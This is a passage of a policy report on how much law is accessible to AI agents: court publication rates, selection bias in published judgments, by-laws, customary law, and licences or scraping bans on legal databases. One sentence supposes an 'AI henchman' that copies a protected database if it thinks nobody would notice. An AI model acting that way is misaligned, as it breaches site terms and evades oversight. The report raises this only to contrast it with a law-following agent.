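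The last step is by far the largest. The Cour de cassation gave 14,700 decisions in 2024, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Références statistiques Justice* (2025). The main first-instance courts completed about 1.4 million civil cases in 2025, excluding those involving separating couples and election disputes, according to the ministry's *Les tribunaux judiciaires* (2026). Some of those cases will have ended without a reasoned judgment, but a reader who saw only the top court's decisions would still see about one for every hundred cases completed in the first-instance courts.

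The share of decisions published can't be calculated from these totals, because a timetable doesn't show how many decisions have gone online. The French entry in Portail e-Justice européen's *Jurisprudence nationale*, last updated in July 2025, describes the Cour de cassation's website as holding all decisions of the ordinary courts, including those of first instance, subject to the timetable. Software can download them directly.

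A working group appointed by the justice minister proposed in Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) that the public versions of future decisions omit the names of judges, lawyers and companies, along with addresses and place names. The group was responding to threats against judges and to firms' worries about trade secrets. It suggested that professional users could get fuller versions under paid agreements. Losing the place names would be the biggest problem for an agent concerned with local law, because a judgment on unlicensed stalls, for example, is much less useful if the reader can't tell which town's by-laws the court applied.

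### Counts from the Czech Republic and beyond

Czech courts treat settled case law as a legal norm, but for years almost nobody could read lower-court decisions. The Czech Ombudsman (2019) reported that in 2016 the public part of the justice ministry's database held 2,875 decisions, of which courts had added about 800 since 2011. The Supreme Administrative Court's database had more than 95,000. Slovakia, with about half the population, had over 1.9 million decisions in a database it launched in 2012. Czech courts have since published more decisions. The Open Government Partnership, which tracks governments' promises on transparency, put the number of lower-court decisions online at more than 22,000 by March 2021.

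| Courts | Published | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, regional courts, civil cases, 2023–24 | About 1.3% | Judgments in those courts |
| Germany, higher administrative courts, 2023–24 | 67.3% | Judgments in those courts |
| France, Cour de cassation | All, due from September 2021 | 14,700 decisions in 2024 |
| France, main first-instance courts | All, due from September 2025 | 1.4 million completed civil cases in 2025 |
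| Czech Republic, ministry database, 2016 | 2,875 decisions | Total not given |
| Slovakia, national database, 2016 | Over 1.9 million decisions | Total not given |

According to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen (2026), the database of court decisions in Germany's most populous state held 210,406 decisions in February 2026, but nobody knew what percentage of judgments the state's courts were publishing. If a search there finds no relevant decision, that is weak evidence that none exists, as it is with a statute database that has gaps.

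Courts can also cut back on publication. Chinese courts put tens of millions of judgments on a national website after 2013, then from about 2021 posted far fewer and took some down. An agent that relies on such a site needs to keep copies of the judgments it uses and to allow for the possibility that a missing judgment was removed.

mySociety found in 2019 that case law in sub-Saharan countries often existed only on paper, in repositories that practising lawyers could not get into. Legal information institutes have since put case law online in several countries. Kenya scores high for case law in the African Law Index, but the score doesn't measure the share of decisions published, so it can't be compared with Germany's 1.3 percent. mySociety also found that domestic case law had been underdeveloped in the countries it studied until the institutes put it online. Judges can hardly build on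 decisions they can't find, so where little case law is online, an AI agent may be missing less settled law than the lack of published decisions suggests.

### The dispute over unreported judgments

Some people do not want all decisions online. Lawyers traditionally read law reports, which are edited collections of the cases that matter to how the law develops, and all other cases are "unreported". At a seminar for African judges in Kampala in October 2019, senior judges objected that publishing every judgment would make the important ones hard to find, and asked whether it would be better to concentrate on a smaller number of reportable cases.

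AfricanLII's *Access to law includes access to unreported cases as well* (2019) replies to them that the complaint is old. In 1988 the editor of Australia's leading law reports warned that such cases would "clog the system" and recommended that courts be restrained in their attitude to unreported judgments. The Australian courts continued to function. AfricanLII knew of no evidence that a decade of online publication by higher courts had caused delay, confusion or more judicial errors.

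AfricanLII's better argument is that readers want different things. A civil lawyer already knows the leading cases on negligence and wants a recent, ordinary case with similar injuries to see how much the court awarded. Law reports leave out such cases because they add nothing to doctrine. AfricanLII therefore treats overload as a design problem. It built a citator, a tool that shows which later cases have relied on a decision, so that a lawyer who finds an obscure judgment can check its standing.

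The judges' complaint still has merit. AfricanLII publishes judgments itself, so it has an interest in the question, and finding "no evidence" of harm does not show that there is none. Some German justice officials also say that more publication would make landmark decisions harder to find without better search tools. Chvojka, who wants far more publication, accepts that unstructured mass publication causes overload and leaves people with "unknown unknowns".

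An agent can read ten thousand judgments in the time a lawyer needs for one, so volume alone is a minor problem for software. The harder task is telling a ruling that settles a question from a hundred that merely mention it, and an agent that gave every judgment equal weight would do this badly. Van Opijnen and colleagues thought the approach of Finland's two highest courts was worth studying. The courts themselves decide which of their decisions set a precedent and put those in separate databases, while still publishing the rest. This satisfies both sides of the Kampala argument, though it gives the judges some extra work.

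### A hypothetical: one thousand eviction appeals

Suppose a court decides 1,000 eviction appeals in a year and tenants win 300. The court publishes only the 100 cases that raise a novel point, and tenants win 60 of those. An agent that learns from the published cases will conclude that tenants win 60 percent of appeals, when they actually win 30 percent.

The error is even larger for most tenants. Tenants won 240 of the 900 unpublished cases, or about 27 percent. A tenant whose case raises nothing new belongs in this group, so an agent that relied on the 60 percent figure to recommend an appeal would be recommending one that tenants usually lose.

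The cause is that the court published wins and losses at different rates. Call the true share of tenant wins *p*, the share of tenant wins that the court publishes *a*, and the share of landlord wins that it publishes *b*. The success rate among published cases is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Here *p* is 0.3. The court published 60 of 300 tenant wins, so *a* is 0.2, and 40 of 700 landlord wins, so *b* is about 0.057. The formula gives a published success rate of 0.6. If *a* and *b* were equal, they would cancel out, and the published rate would match the true rate however few cases the court released. In a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 appeals, the tenants' success rate would usually be within nine points of 30 percent.

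So an agent gets a misleading picture of outcomes because of how decisions are chosen for publication, not simply because few are published. Germany's 1.3 percent would be a good sample if it were drawn at random. But as Bitkom points out, courts and parties pick the decisions they think especially worth publishing, and these differ from the everyday work of the lower courts. The share of judgments that AI applications would need depends on how the courts choose, which helps explain why officials in North Rhine-Westphalia could give no general answer when asked about it.

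An agent needs totals from another source to correct the bias, because it can't work out *a* or *b* from the published cases, however carefully it reads them. If the court's annual statistics record 300 tenant wins in 1,000 appeals, the agent should use that figure for the odds and the published judgments for the reasoning. Where officials don't know how many decisions their courts make, as in parts of Germany, the agent should not give a percentage.

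People also mistake an unrepresentative set of judgments for a court's whole output. In 2025 the newspaper *Die Welt* ranked the regional court in Bayreuth as Germany's worst, on the grounds that the Federal Court of Justice had overturned 100 percent of its judgments. RWI's *Deutscher Meister im Fehlurteil?* (2025) called this a statistical misrepresentation. The Federal Court of Justice can overturn only the judgments that reach it, which are a small and unusual part of any regional court's work.

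### When a selection is enough

The bias matters much less if the agent only needs the rule. Suppose the court in one of the 100 published appeals held that a landlord must send the tenant a written notice stating the sum owed before going to court. An agent working for a landlord can learn from that decision that it must send the notice, and the duty is the same whether tenants win 30 or 60 percent of appeals.

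Selecting for novelty can even help, because a court that publishes the cases that settle new points and leaves out those that apply old ones releases most of the rules in a tenth of the pages. German judges defend selective publication on roughly these grounds. They argue that first-instance courts mostly deal with situations the highest courts have already resolved, so the lower courts' decisions add nothing to the law.

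This defence works for precise rules such as the notice requirement, but it is weaker for standards. If a statute allows eviction when a tenant is "seriously" behind with the rent, the 900 routine decisions show how far behind that is in practice. The published ones will tend to involve unusual facts, such as a tenant whose bank had frozen the account, and an agent that learned from them could set the threshold too high or too low. The Federal Administrative Court made a similar point in 1997. It held that applying an accepted principle to facts that have had little attention can itself develop the law, and that whether a decision deserves publication depends on the interests of its likely readers, even if the answer seemed obvious to the judge.

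Publishing only some decisions can also hide disagreement among judges. If half the judges in the unpublished cases excused a missing notice, the single published ruling would make the law look more settled than it is. The landlord's agent would then err on the side of caution by sending a notice it might not have needed. The same mistake is more serious for a tenant's agent, which might advise the tenant to stop paying for a lawyer and rely on the missing notice.

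How much this matters to law-following AI depends on how strict the agent is. An agent that refuses whatever a published rule forbids can manage with a good selection of rulings from the higher courts, which European countries publish best. An agent that may take some legal risks, an option O'Keefe and colleagues leave open, also needs to know how likely courts are to rule against it. So does an agent that treats the law as a prediction of what courts will do. To estimate that likelihood, either agent would need the ordinary decisions of the lower courts, which were barely online in most of the EU countries in the 2017 study.

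## Country cases on secondary legislation, local rules and unwritten law

Ministers, agencies and councils produce far more law than legislatures do. Nobody has surveyed this secondary legislation worldwide the way Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann surveyed statutes.

The closest substitute is a table of yes-or-no answers in the World Bank's *Global Indicators of Regulatory Governance*, which covers 186 economies and the EU. About 120 of the economies have their current secondary regulations on a single government website, compared with about 135 for statutes. About 30 have no single place for secondary regulations, even on paper. The table is undated, but the answers are probably from around 2018, because it uses the name Eswatini, adopted that year, and North Macedonia's old name, dropped in 2019.

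The World Bank got these answers by sending a questionnaire to more than 1,500 experts. The Open Government Partnership, which analysed the results, warns that a country can get a yes even if its collection is incomplete, irregularly updated or full of errors. It also warns that the questions cover only national practice. The table has a yes for regular updates in Seychelles, for example, though the Partnership reports that the country makes major revisions to its laws only about once every ten years.

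Two other measures help a little. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Rulemaking* (2023), 63 percent of the member countries assessed had rulemaking data online, but fewer than a quarter of the websites included the final regulations. SIGMA's *Accessibility of primary and secondary legislation in practice* scores whether all secondary legislation is online, but SIGMA works mainly with the EU's neighbours.

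The rest of the evidence comes from individual countries. A case can show that a gap exists and how it works, but not how common such gaps are. The cases are also a skewed sample, since governments that have counted their scattered rules have usually started to collect them.

### From the statute to the pavement

Say a woman asks an agent to help her sell hot food from a trolley on a pavement in Cape Town. The agent has to work down through at least five layers of rules.

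| Rule | What it settles for her | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses Act 1991, a national statute | She needs a licence to sell meals, and the city may regulate street trading | Free online |
| National food hygiene regulations, 2018 | She needs a certificate from the local authority before she handles food | National gazette |
| Cape Town's Informal Trading By-law, 2009, as amended | She needs a permit where the city has laid out trading bays | Provincial gazette |
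| The council's trading plan for the area | Whether that pavement has any bays | A council decision, outside the by-law |
| The conditions on her permit | Which bay she may use, and on what terms | A document the city issues to her |

The statute is the easiest of these to find but has the least information about where she may stand. The items in the last two rows determine whether she commits an offence by parking her trolley on a particular corner, and neither is legislation in the ordinary sense.

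Trading areas can also change while the by-law stays the same. The City of Cape Town's *Informal Trading Amendment By-law 2025*, published in June 2025, added a definition of "decommission" for cases where the council cancels an area for mobile businesses. An agent with a perfect copy of the by-law could still send a trader to an area that the council had since cancelled.

### South Africa's municipalities

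South Africa's 257 municipalities cover the whole country, and all of them can make by-laws. Under section 162 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, a municipality may enforce a by-law only after it appears in the province's gazette, and by-laws "must be accessible to the public".

LawLibrary's *Municipal By-laws*, the main free collection, lists 11 of South Africa's municipalities, or about 4 percent. They include Johannesburg, Cape Town and eThekwini (the Durban area), which together have more than a fifth of the population. Kempe (2023), in *Open By-laws is now a part of Law Library*, wrote ten years after he started the project that it was "still a long way away" from having every municipality's by-laws, and asked for donors to pay for more. National law is much better documented. For example, LawLibrary's text of the Municipal Systems Act, *Local Government* (2000),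 lists dated amendments up to November 2022.

A paid subscription can fill much of the gap. Sabinet's *South African Municipal By-Laws* (2026) offers subscribers what the company describes as all the country's by-laws from 1995 to the present. If that is right, most of this law already exists in digital form, and an agent's access to it depends on whether its developer or user has paid.

Some by-laws are older than 1995, however. Before 1996, what is now Cape Town was 30 separate municipalities, and their by-laws stayed in force after the municipalities were merged. Nova News reports that the city repealed 514 of these in 2007, another 302 in 2016 and the last 213 in June 2025. Some dated from the 1890s. Until the final repeal, different rules could apply in different parts of the city, so an agent needed to know the pre-1996 municipal boundaries.

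Officials find this difficult too. At a workshop that du Plessis, Kaywood and colleagues organised in Cape Town in June 2025, local government staff said that regulations from before 1994 remain in effect alongside newer laws and that even lawyers struggle with the conflicts between them (*Urban_Law@work for Developmental Local Government in South Africa*, 2025). Very few municipalities have anyone whose job is to track changes in the law. Provinces also make their own laws. A trader in Soweto, for instance, has to take account of the Gauteng Township Economy Development Act of 2022, which does not apply in Cape Town.

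### Seychelles and Uganda

Some governments go many years without updating their consolidated laws. In August 2015, according to the Mail & Guardian, the latest consolidations dated from 2006 in Zambia, 2000 in Uganda and 1991 in Seychelles. A reader in Seychelles therefore had to find 24 years of amendments. The Open Government Partnership later reported that gazettes more than five years old were difficult to get in Seychelles, and that the government found consolidation costly and labour-intensive.

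Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose the legislature had amended its trading statute every four years after 1991. By 2015 a reader would have needed six amendments, and only the latest two would have been in gazettes less than five years old. Even with an independent 90 percent chance of finding each amendment, the reader would have had only about a 53 percent chance of finding all six (0.9⁶). A careful agent that found five might never notice that one was missing.

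Uganda has since replaced its 2000 revised edition of principal laws with a new one, which took effect in July 2024. The new edition renumbered the chapters, so the Penal Code Act moved from chapter 120 to chapter 128. A model that learned Ugandan law from older judgments will have learned the old numbers, so an agent using it should search for Acts by name.

Printed law can also be lost. A fire on 18 April 2021 destroyed the southern African holdings in the University of Cape Town Libraries' government publications collection. The libraries' guide to African legislation now refers readers to online sources and other libraries.

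### India

India's statutes passed all five checks in the 2021 survey, and every entry in the country's row of the World Bank's table is "yes". But the official website, India Code, used to be much less useful than those results suggest. A law student told the Central Information Commission, which hears complaints about access to government information, that India Code had given him an Act without any of its amendments. The decision is on Indian Kanoon, a free legal search engine. The Commission fined the government's legislative department 10,000 rupees, according to Inc42's *All Laws, Acts Enforced In India To Be Available On India Code*. The department challenged the Commission in the Delhi High Court, which ended up monitoring the construction of a new website.

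The court's directions, as described in the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *India Code Website*, come close to specifying what a law-following agent would need. The India Code site was to have all central and state Acts, rules, regulations, notifications and circulars as machine-readable PDFs, and readers had to be able to follow the law from the parent Act down to the subordinate legislation.

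The government has been slower to carry this out. DAKSH (2021), an Indian research organisation, was still recommending that the government turn India Code into a single source for laws and adopt a policy on publishing subordinate legislation. The government also has a separate database on its web portal, which it describes as including all central and state rules. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Rules and regulations* notes that the database has very few instruments for some states and no information about amendments or revocations. An agent that found a rule from the 1940s there could not tell from the database whether the rule was still in force.

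### New Zealand

The World Bank's table also lists New Zealand as having secondary regulations on a government website. In July 2025 its attorney-general, Judith Collins, said of the country's secondary legislation in *Secondary Legislation Access To Be Improved* that "no one knows how much there is". Estimates ranged from 7,500 to 10,000 instruments from about 100 agencies, plus those of every local authority. Some were on agencies' websites, others were in the gazette or newspapers, and some did not seem to be public.

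The government promised in 2016 to put all its secondary legislation online in one place. Its lawyers first had to work out which documents counted, because agencies had issued rules under many names. A plan for agencies to send everything to a central publisher proved too costly and risky. Under the *Legislation Amendment Act 2026*, agencies publish their own rules online, and software collects them for the official legislation website.

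The Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Legislation Amendment Bill* (2025) reports that, in trials, the software collected 784 instruments from 21 agencies in 2023 and had 7,306 from 91 agencies by 17 April 2025. Roughly 120 agencies administer such rules. If the remaining 29 have as many instruments on average as the first 91, about 80 each, the total would be around 9,600, near the top of the estimates. This is a rough figure because the missing agencies may be smaller than average and the software had probably collected some documents that are not legislation.

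The results are now on the official website as a pilot, and the Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Agency-published legislation available on this website* lists the known problems. The collection is incomplete, and the software updates only about half of the agency collections daily. The website also shows an instrument as in force unless its title or metadata gives a different status. An agent that relies on this label could refuse a lawful task because of a rule that an agency revoked years ago.

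The collection includes no local by-laws. If the street market described earlier were in New Zealand, its by-laws could still be in a binder, even though the country has worked on the problem for ten years.

### Local codes in the United States

American cities and counties regulate zoning, business licences, noise and much else through local ordinances. Most publish them through private companies, which arrange the ordinances into a code and host it. The Library of Congress's *Municipal Codes* (2013) listed nine such companies and noted that none of their sites had every municipal code.

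Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, gathered the codes of 9,239 US cities and counties, which they describe as nearly all those publicly available. They needed character recognition software to handle the many document formats. The collection covers roughly a quarter of the 38,700 or so counties, municipalities and townships counted by the US census. Some of the rest may have no code to publish, since many townships have few powers.

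The missing places are probably not typical. *Zoning in American Cities* (2025), which used the largest of the private databases, warns that the database may leave out smaller and poorer places because the service costs money. New ordinances can also take time to appear in it.

Even when a town's code is in LOCUS, finding the law that applies there may be hard. *Local Law Lookup*, a free search tool built on LOCUS, includes only one representative code per county, so a user's town may be missing. It has no effective dates or amendment history, and it does not determine whether the state, county or city controls a given question. Its makers tell users to check the official code, which an agent could also do wherever that code is online.

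### Traffic orders in the United Kingdom

Developers of self-driving cars have already met this problem. In the UK, local authorities set speed limits, parking restrictions and road closures through traffic regulation orders. According to the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a 2018 government study found that these orders were hard to access, had no central point of reference and were not in a standard machine-readable format. Companies that needed the data were collecting it by hand.

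The government has since built a central store for it, the *Digital traffic regulation orders (D-TRO) service*, partly with automated vehicles in mind. Authorities upload a digital extract of each order, which has no legal force of its own. If someone types 30 for a 20 mph limit, a car that relies on the data will break the law.

Authorities do not yet have to use the service. AppyWay, a company that sells software for digitising traffic regulation orders, reported in late September 2026 in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that Parliament still had to vote on the detailed regulations. Its chief executive led an open letter, reported in TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, which argued that automated vehicles would be unable to comply with the rules of the road without machine-readable orders.

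The letter overstates the case, since cars can also read road signs. The trader in Cape Town cannot rely on signs, because nothing on the pavement has to show which goods her permit covers.

### Standards that become law and stay on sale

Governments often adopt technical rules that somebody else has written. A regulation may require wiring or ladders to meet a named standard without reproducing its text, a practice American lawyers call incorporation by reference. The private body that wrote the standard usually claims copyright and sells copies. The trader in Cape Town will have the same problem if she cooks with bottled gas, because South Africa's rules on gas installations refer to a standard that the national standards bureau sells.

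US federal regulations incorporate thousands of such standards. An agency may incorporate a standard only if it is "reasonably available", which doesn't have to mean free. The Office of the Federal Register keeps a copy that people can make an appointment to see.

American courts have gradually made it easier to post these texts. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court sided with a man who had posted the building codes of Anna and Savoy, two small Texas towns, on his website. The towns had adopted a private organisation's model code, and the court held that copyright did not protect the code as the law of those towns. It distinguished this from a law that only refers to an outside standard.

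Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal materials online, had posted standards that federal regulations incorporate by reference. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a second appeals court held that posting them for free and without commercial purpose was fair use, an exception to copyright. It did not decide whether standards lose their copyright when they become law.

Most developers of AI agents are businesses, so the 2023 ruling does not settle their position. In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a company that posts building codes online, to take down standards while a lawsuit against it went ahead. The judge thought its fair use defence was likely to succeed.

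Standards bodies have meanwhile asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep their copyright in standards that become law if they put them online for anyone to read free. The bill won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but fell short of the two thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. It would let publishers require readers to open an account first, which may only slightly inconvenience a person but could shut out an AI agent.

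Standards bodies mainly argue that sales pay for the committees that write and update the standards, and that if they lost that income, governments would have to fund the work or do without it. Public.Resource.Org replies that nobody should have to pay to read a rule they must obey. Many standards bodies already offer free read-only access to some of their texts, so the two positions are closer than they appear from the lawsuits.

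In the EU, the dispute concerned harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that meets one is legally presumed to satisfy the corresponding requirements of EU law. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for four of these standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused on copyright grounds.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards requested. The case concerned access to documents held by an EU institution, so the judgment did not abolish copyright in standards or require anyone to post them all online. Somebody may still have to request a harmonised standard before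 an AI agent can use it.

### Rules that only officials can see

The rules that officials apply can also differ from their department's published rules. The UK Home Office's published policy was normally to release foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation. From April 2006 to September 2008, its caseworkers instead applied an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them.

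In *Lumba* (2011), brought by two of the detainees, the UK Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful. A majority awarded only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained both men under its published policy and would have done so.

An agent working for a detainee in 2007 would have found the published policy and described the law correctly, but its prediction of what would happen to the detainee would have been badly wrong. An agent working in the Home Office would also have had the internal instructions, and would have broken the law by following them. Access to more documents helps an agent only if it can tell which ones it may lawfully apply. Courts have given different answers to the separate question of whether an unpublished rule binds anyone.

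### Customary law

Customary law can be public within the community that follows it and still leave nothing for software to read. In Ghana, the constitution makes customary law part of the common law. Chiefs, families or clans are usually estimated to control about 80 percent of the country's land under customary ownership, so an agent helping someone buy a plot there has to deal with customary law in most cases.

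Courts have developed several ways to establish what a custom is. In *Angu v Attah* (1916), an appeal from the Gold Coast (now Ghana), the Privy Council in London treated custom as a fact that a party had to prove by calling witnesses who knew it, until it had been proved so often that judges could accept it without further proof. Ghana's Courts Act of 1993 makes custom a question of law for the judge, who can consult earlier cases and textbooks. If doubt remains, the judge can hold an inquiry and ask a house of chiefs, an official body of traditional leaders, for its view.

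Each of these methods produces some text, and an agent can read the judgments. But a judgment records what one court accepted about one community on the evidence it had, and practice may have changed since. The South African Constitutional Court faced this problem in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), when it had to decide whether a Tsonga man needed his first wife's consent to marry a second. The lower courts had gathered too little evidence, so the judges asked for more. They received statements from people in such marriages, traditional leaders and scholars, who did not all agree. The court found that custom required the man at least to inform his first wife. It then developed the rule to require her consent, relying on the constitution's guarantees of equality and dignity.

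An agent searching for the rule a month earlier would have found conflicting accounts, and averaging them would not have given the court's answer.

One possible solution is to write customs down, and Ghana's constitution gives its National House of Chiefs the task of working towards a codified version. The risk is that the written version replaces the practice it describes. Colonial officials in southern Africa recorded customs mostly by talking to chiefs and older men, and courts applied the written rules long after communities had changed what they did. South African lawyers therefore distinguish "official" customary law, found in codes and old judgments, from "living" customary law, which people actually follow.

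In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), the Constitutional Court struck down the official rule that a man's property passed to his eldest male relative. The majority said the rule had developed where the heir also took on a duty to support the family, and that the official version had not kept pace with how families lived. An agent searching online for customary law will mostly find official versions like this one, and a summary of an old code could be wrong about both what people do and what a court would now enforce.

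Customary law and by-laws can both apply on the same street. Du Plessis and colleagues describe Buffalo City, a municipality in South Africa's Eastern Cape with formal suburbs, informal settlements and areas under customary authority. Officials at the 2025 workshop said that uniform by-laws often fail or meet resistance in such places, especially where the municipality has sidelined traditional leaders. Du Plessis and colleagues also report calls for more recognition of local custom. That recognition would suit residents better but give an AI agent less text to work from.

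Some customary rules are easy to find in published cases. Ghanaian courts, for example, have held many times that the head of a family needs the consent of its principal members to sell family land. But to apply this rule, an agent also has to know who the head and principal members of the particular family are. Who they are depends partly on whether the community traces descent through the mother or the father, and partly on what the family has decided, so the agent's user will have to ask the family.

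## Law that is online but closed to software

Suppose the clerk in the market town scans the binder of by-laws and posts the pages on the town's website. Residents can now read them at home, but an AI agent may still be unable to search the text, tell whether it is current, or use it without breaking the site's rules.

### Scanned pages and missing dates

A scan is only a picture of a page until software turns it into text. LawLibrary, which hosts South African by-laws, scans most of its documents, and its *Terms of Use* warn that text recognition may introduce errors. If the software reads 99.9 percent of characters correctly, a page of 3,000 characters will have about three mistakes. Reading "the" as "tbe" does no harm, but reading a 3 as an 8 would change the gap that stalls must leave for a fire engine.

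An accurate text can also be out of date. The British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII), a charity, publishes all its legislation as it was first passed. BAILII's *Frequently Asked Questions* refer readers who need the amended text to the government's database. An agent that opens an Act on BAILII without reading that page could apply wording that Parliament changed years ago. For judgments, BAILII advises readers to check for appeals in textbooks and citators, because the appeal ruling may have a different case name or may not be on BAILII.

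### Registration and payment

Databases that required a login scored no marks in the 2021 survey of legislation. But an agent can often register on its user's behalf, so payment is usually the bigger obstacle.

Governments face this obstacle too. Laws.Africa's *Why access to African law matters* describes African governments that lack the staff to manage their own legislation, hand the work to private companies, and then buy back the laws under licences that restrict reuse.

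Laws.Africa, which wants governments to own their legislation, lets non-profits use its texts for free but charges businesses. They pay at least 42,000 rand (very roughly $2,500) per country per month to get its full collection through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. At that minimum, the monthly cost per user in one country would be 4.20 rand for a product with 10,000 users and 420 rand for a product with 100. Every plan includes Cape Town's by-laws at no extra charge, so the food trader's agent could get the by-law more cheaply than the national statute behind it.

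Researchers can apply to Laws.Africa for free access. Under its *Legal Knowledge Platform Free Research Access*, they usually get a one-off copy or short-term API access, and they may not train a model on the texts without a written agreement. A one-off copy is fine for a study, but an agent that relied on it would soon be using outdated law.

### Rules against automated access

Many websites have a file that lists which pages automated visitors may open. These visitors can ignore the file, but the website can then block them. The Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII) uses such a file to put its case law off limits to all automated visitors. Its stated reasons are people's privacy, requests from courts to remove or anonymise judgments, and the licence conditions under which it received the data.

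BAILII's *Terms of Service* prohibit bulk downloading, storing the web versions of judgments, and including them in another program's output. BAILII blocks entire domains that use automated tools without permission.

The New Zealand institute NZLII, which is part of AustLII, has the strictest policy. It bans AI systems from using its material at any stage, including when they retrieve a document to answer a question. The ban applies even if a person obtained the text by hand, so someone who pasted a statute from NZLII into a chatbot would breach it. AustLII's own policy had no such clauses in November 2025, though NZLII says in its policy that AustLII also blocks AI use of its whole collection.

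NZLII tells developers to get documents from their original sources. That is easy for a current New Zealand statute, which is on the official website, but much harder for an old judgment if NZLII made the only scan.

These rules put a law-following agent at a disadvantage. An AI henchman would copy the database if it thought nobody would notice, but a law-following agent respects copyright and perhaps website terms, so it may have to avoid reading the law it is supposed to follow. It is unclear how far the law requires this, because website terms may not bind a visitor who never agreed to them, and the website's owner often has no copyright in the statutes and judgments themselves.

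A Canadian lawsuit might have settled both questions. In November 2024 the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) sued Caseway, which sells an AI legal assistant, alleging that it had copied 3.5 million records. Practice Source's *Canlii Takes AI Legal Research Outfit, Caseway, To Court* reports that CanLII claimed copyright because it had reviewed, catalogued and annotated the documents. Caseway's founder, Alistair Vigier, responded in Law360 Canada's *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping* that the company was already avoiding CanLII's data. He added that he had never seen or accepted CanLII's terms, and that the suit could hold back tools that widen access to legal information.

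CanLII and Caseway AI settled their copyright suit in March 2026, according to *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026). The terms are confidential and no court ruled on the claims, so other developers have learned little about what they may do.

### What the publishers fear

Free legal websites cost money to run. AustLII (2025) reports over 450 million page requests a year, or about 1.2 million a day. If AI agents answered 12,000 questions a day and opened 100 judgments for each, they would double that traffic. LawLibrary bans scraping (mass copying by software) because it says scraping raises the costs of a donor-funded service. BAILII also worries about losing visitors, because it needs to show sponsors how many people use its website and can't count those who get its judgments elsewhere.

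This is a strong case against copying a whole database without permission. It is weaker against an agent that opens one judgment for one user, because that costs the publisher about as much as a visit from the user would. NZLII's policy treats bulk copying and opening a single judgment alike.

The publishers allow some uses of AI. CanLII has its own AI search assistant, and Laws.Africa offers a search service built for AI agents through its *Legal Knowledge Platform* and handles the indexing and updates. A developer that pays for such a service gets current text and permission to use it, and the payment helps cover the publisher's server costs. But each publisher covers only some places and sets its own terms, so an agent meant to work everywhere would need many contracts.

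### Licences for judgments in five jurisdictions

Courts and governments also set conditions on reuse. *Licensing of Reuse of Judgments* (Baste, Esayas and Langford, 2024) compares five jurisdictions for the Council of Europe, using official documents and seven interviews with officials. The table gives the position in April 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Ordinary reuse | Reuse in bulk or by software |
|---|---|---|
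| England and Wales | Allowed under an open licence, without approval | Needs a separate licence, which officials must approve |
| France | Allowed under an open licence, plus each database's own terms | Open to anyone who registers for the main courts' API, within quotas |
| Estonia | No licence, but a test that visitors are human | Needs the justice ministry's approval, on terms it does not publish |
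| Finland | No licence | Open API with no conditions on reuse |
| Norway | No conditions on Supreme Court decisions | Only three private publishers receive the lower courts' decisions |

France sets quotas mainly to keep the system running. A user could download 10,000 decisions at a time, so the 518,000 decisions of the Cour de cassation would have taken at least 52 downloads, a minor inconvenience for software. Estonia's restrictions are a real barrier, because the ministry did not advertise its API and only six organisations had access, including a bank and a newspaper.

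Norway was the most closed. One of its three publishers, Lovdata, published about 3 percent of all judgments in 2020, and some of what the three publish is available only to subscribers. EU rules on public data require conditions on reuse to be objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and Baste and colleagues question whether Norway's arrangement complies.

Officials in several of these places said the restrictions were meant to protect the people named in judgments, preserve copyright where the state holds it, and prevent uses that might interfere with the courts. France has made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide, punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. An agent in France may therefore estimate how courts treat a certain kind of case, but not how a particular judge does.

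England and Wales rely on case-by-case approval instead. Under The National Archives' *When you need permission*, the guidance in force in 2026, anyone who wants to search judgments "in bulk" with software needs a licence for computational analysis. People don't need to apply to read judgments or download them one at a time as needed. An agent therefore seems free to open three judgments to answer one user's question, but a company needs a licence to index the whole collection. The guidance does not specify how many judgments count as bulk, and Baste and colleagues thought in 2024 that, on a strict reading, even an AI summary might need the licence.

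Applying is free, but applicants must answer 29 questions on matters such as bias, privacy and the dignity of the courts. The National Archives' *Find case law licenses* reports that the Archives had granted 40 licences and refused one application by April 2025. Officials have more control than the refusal rate suggests, because they often ask applicants to change their plans before a decision is made. The listed licensees include LexisNexis, several universities and many small AI companies, but none of the developers of the leading general-purpose models.

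According to The National Archives' *Transactional and R&D licences*, the one applicant who was refused wanted to let members of the public ask whether a person had a record of serious crime and get a yes or no. One objection was that the collection of judgments is incomplete, so a "no" would not be conclusive. The same is true when an agent searches for a ruling and finds none.

BAILII refers people who want bulk data to the National Archives, whose service covers the higher courts and tribunals of England and Wales. A developer would have to obtain most Scottish and Northern Irish judgments elsewhere.

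### Privacy and the right to take judgments down

A court may realise after publication that a judgment identifies a child or a victim of trafficking, and order its removal. By then, software may have copied it. Baste and colleagues describe a European country, which they do not name, that put many judgments online without removing any names. Financial companies began downloading the judgments for purposes the government thought improper. The government took everything down, but the copies stayed in circulation.

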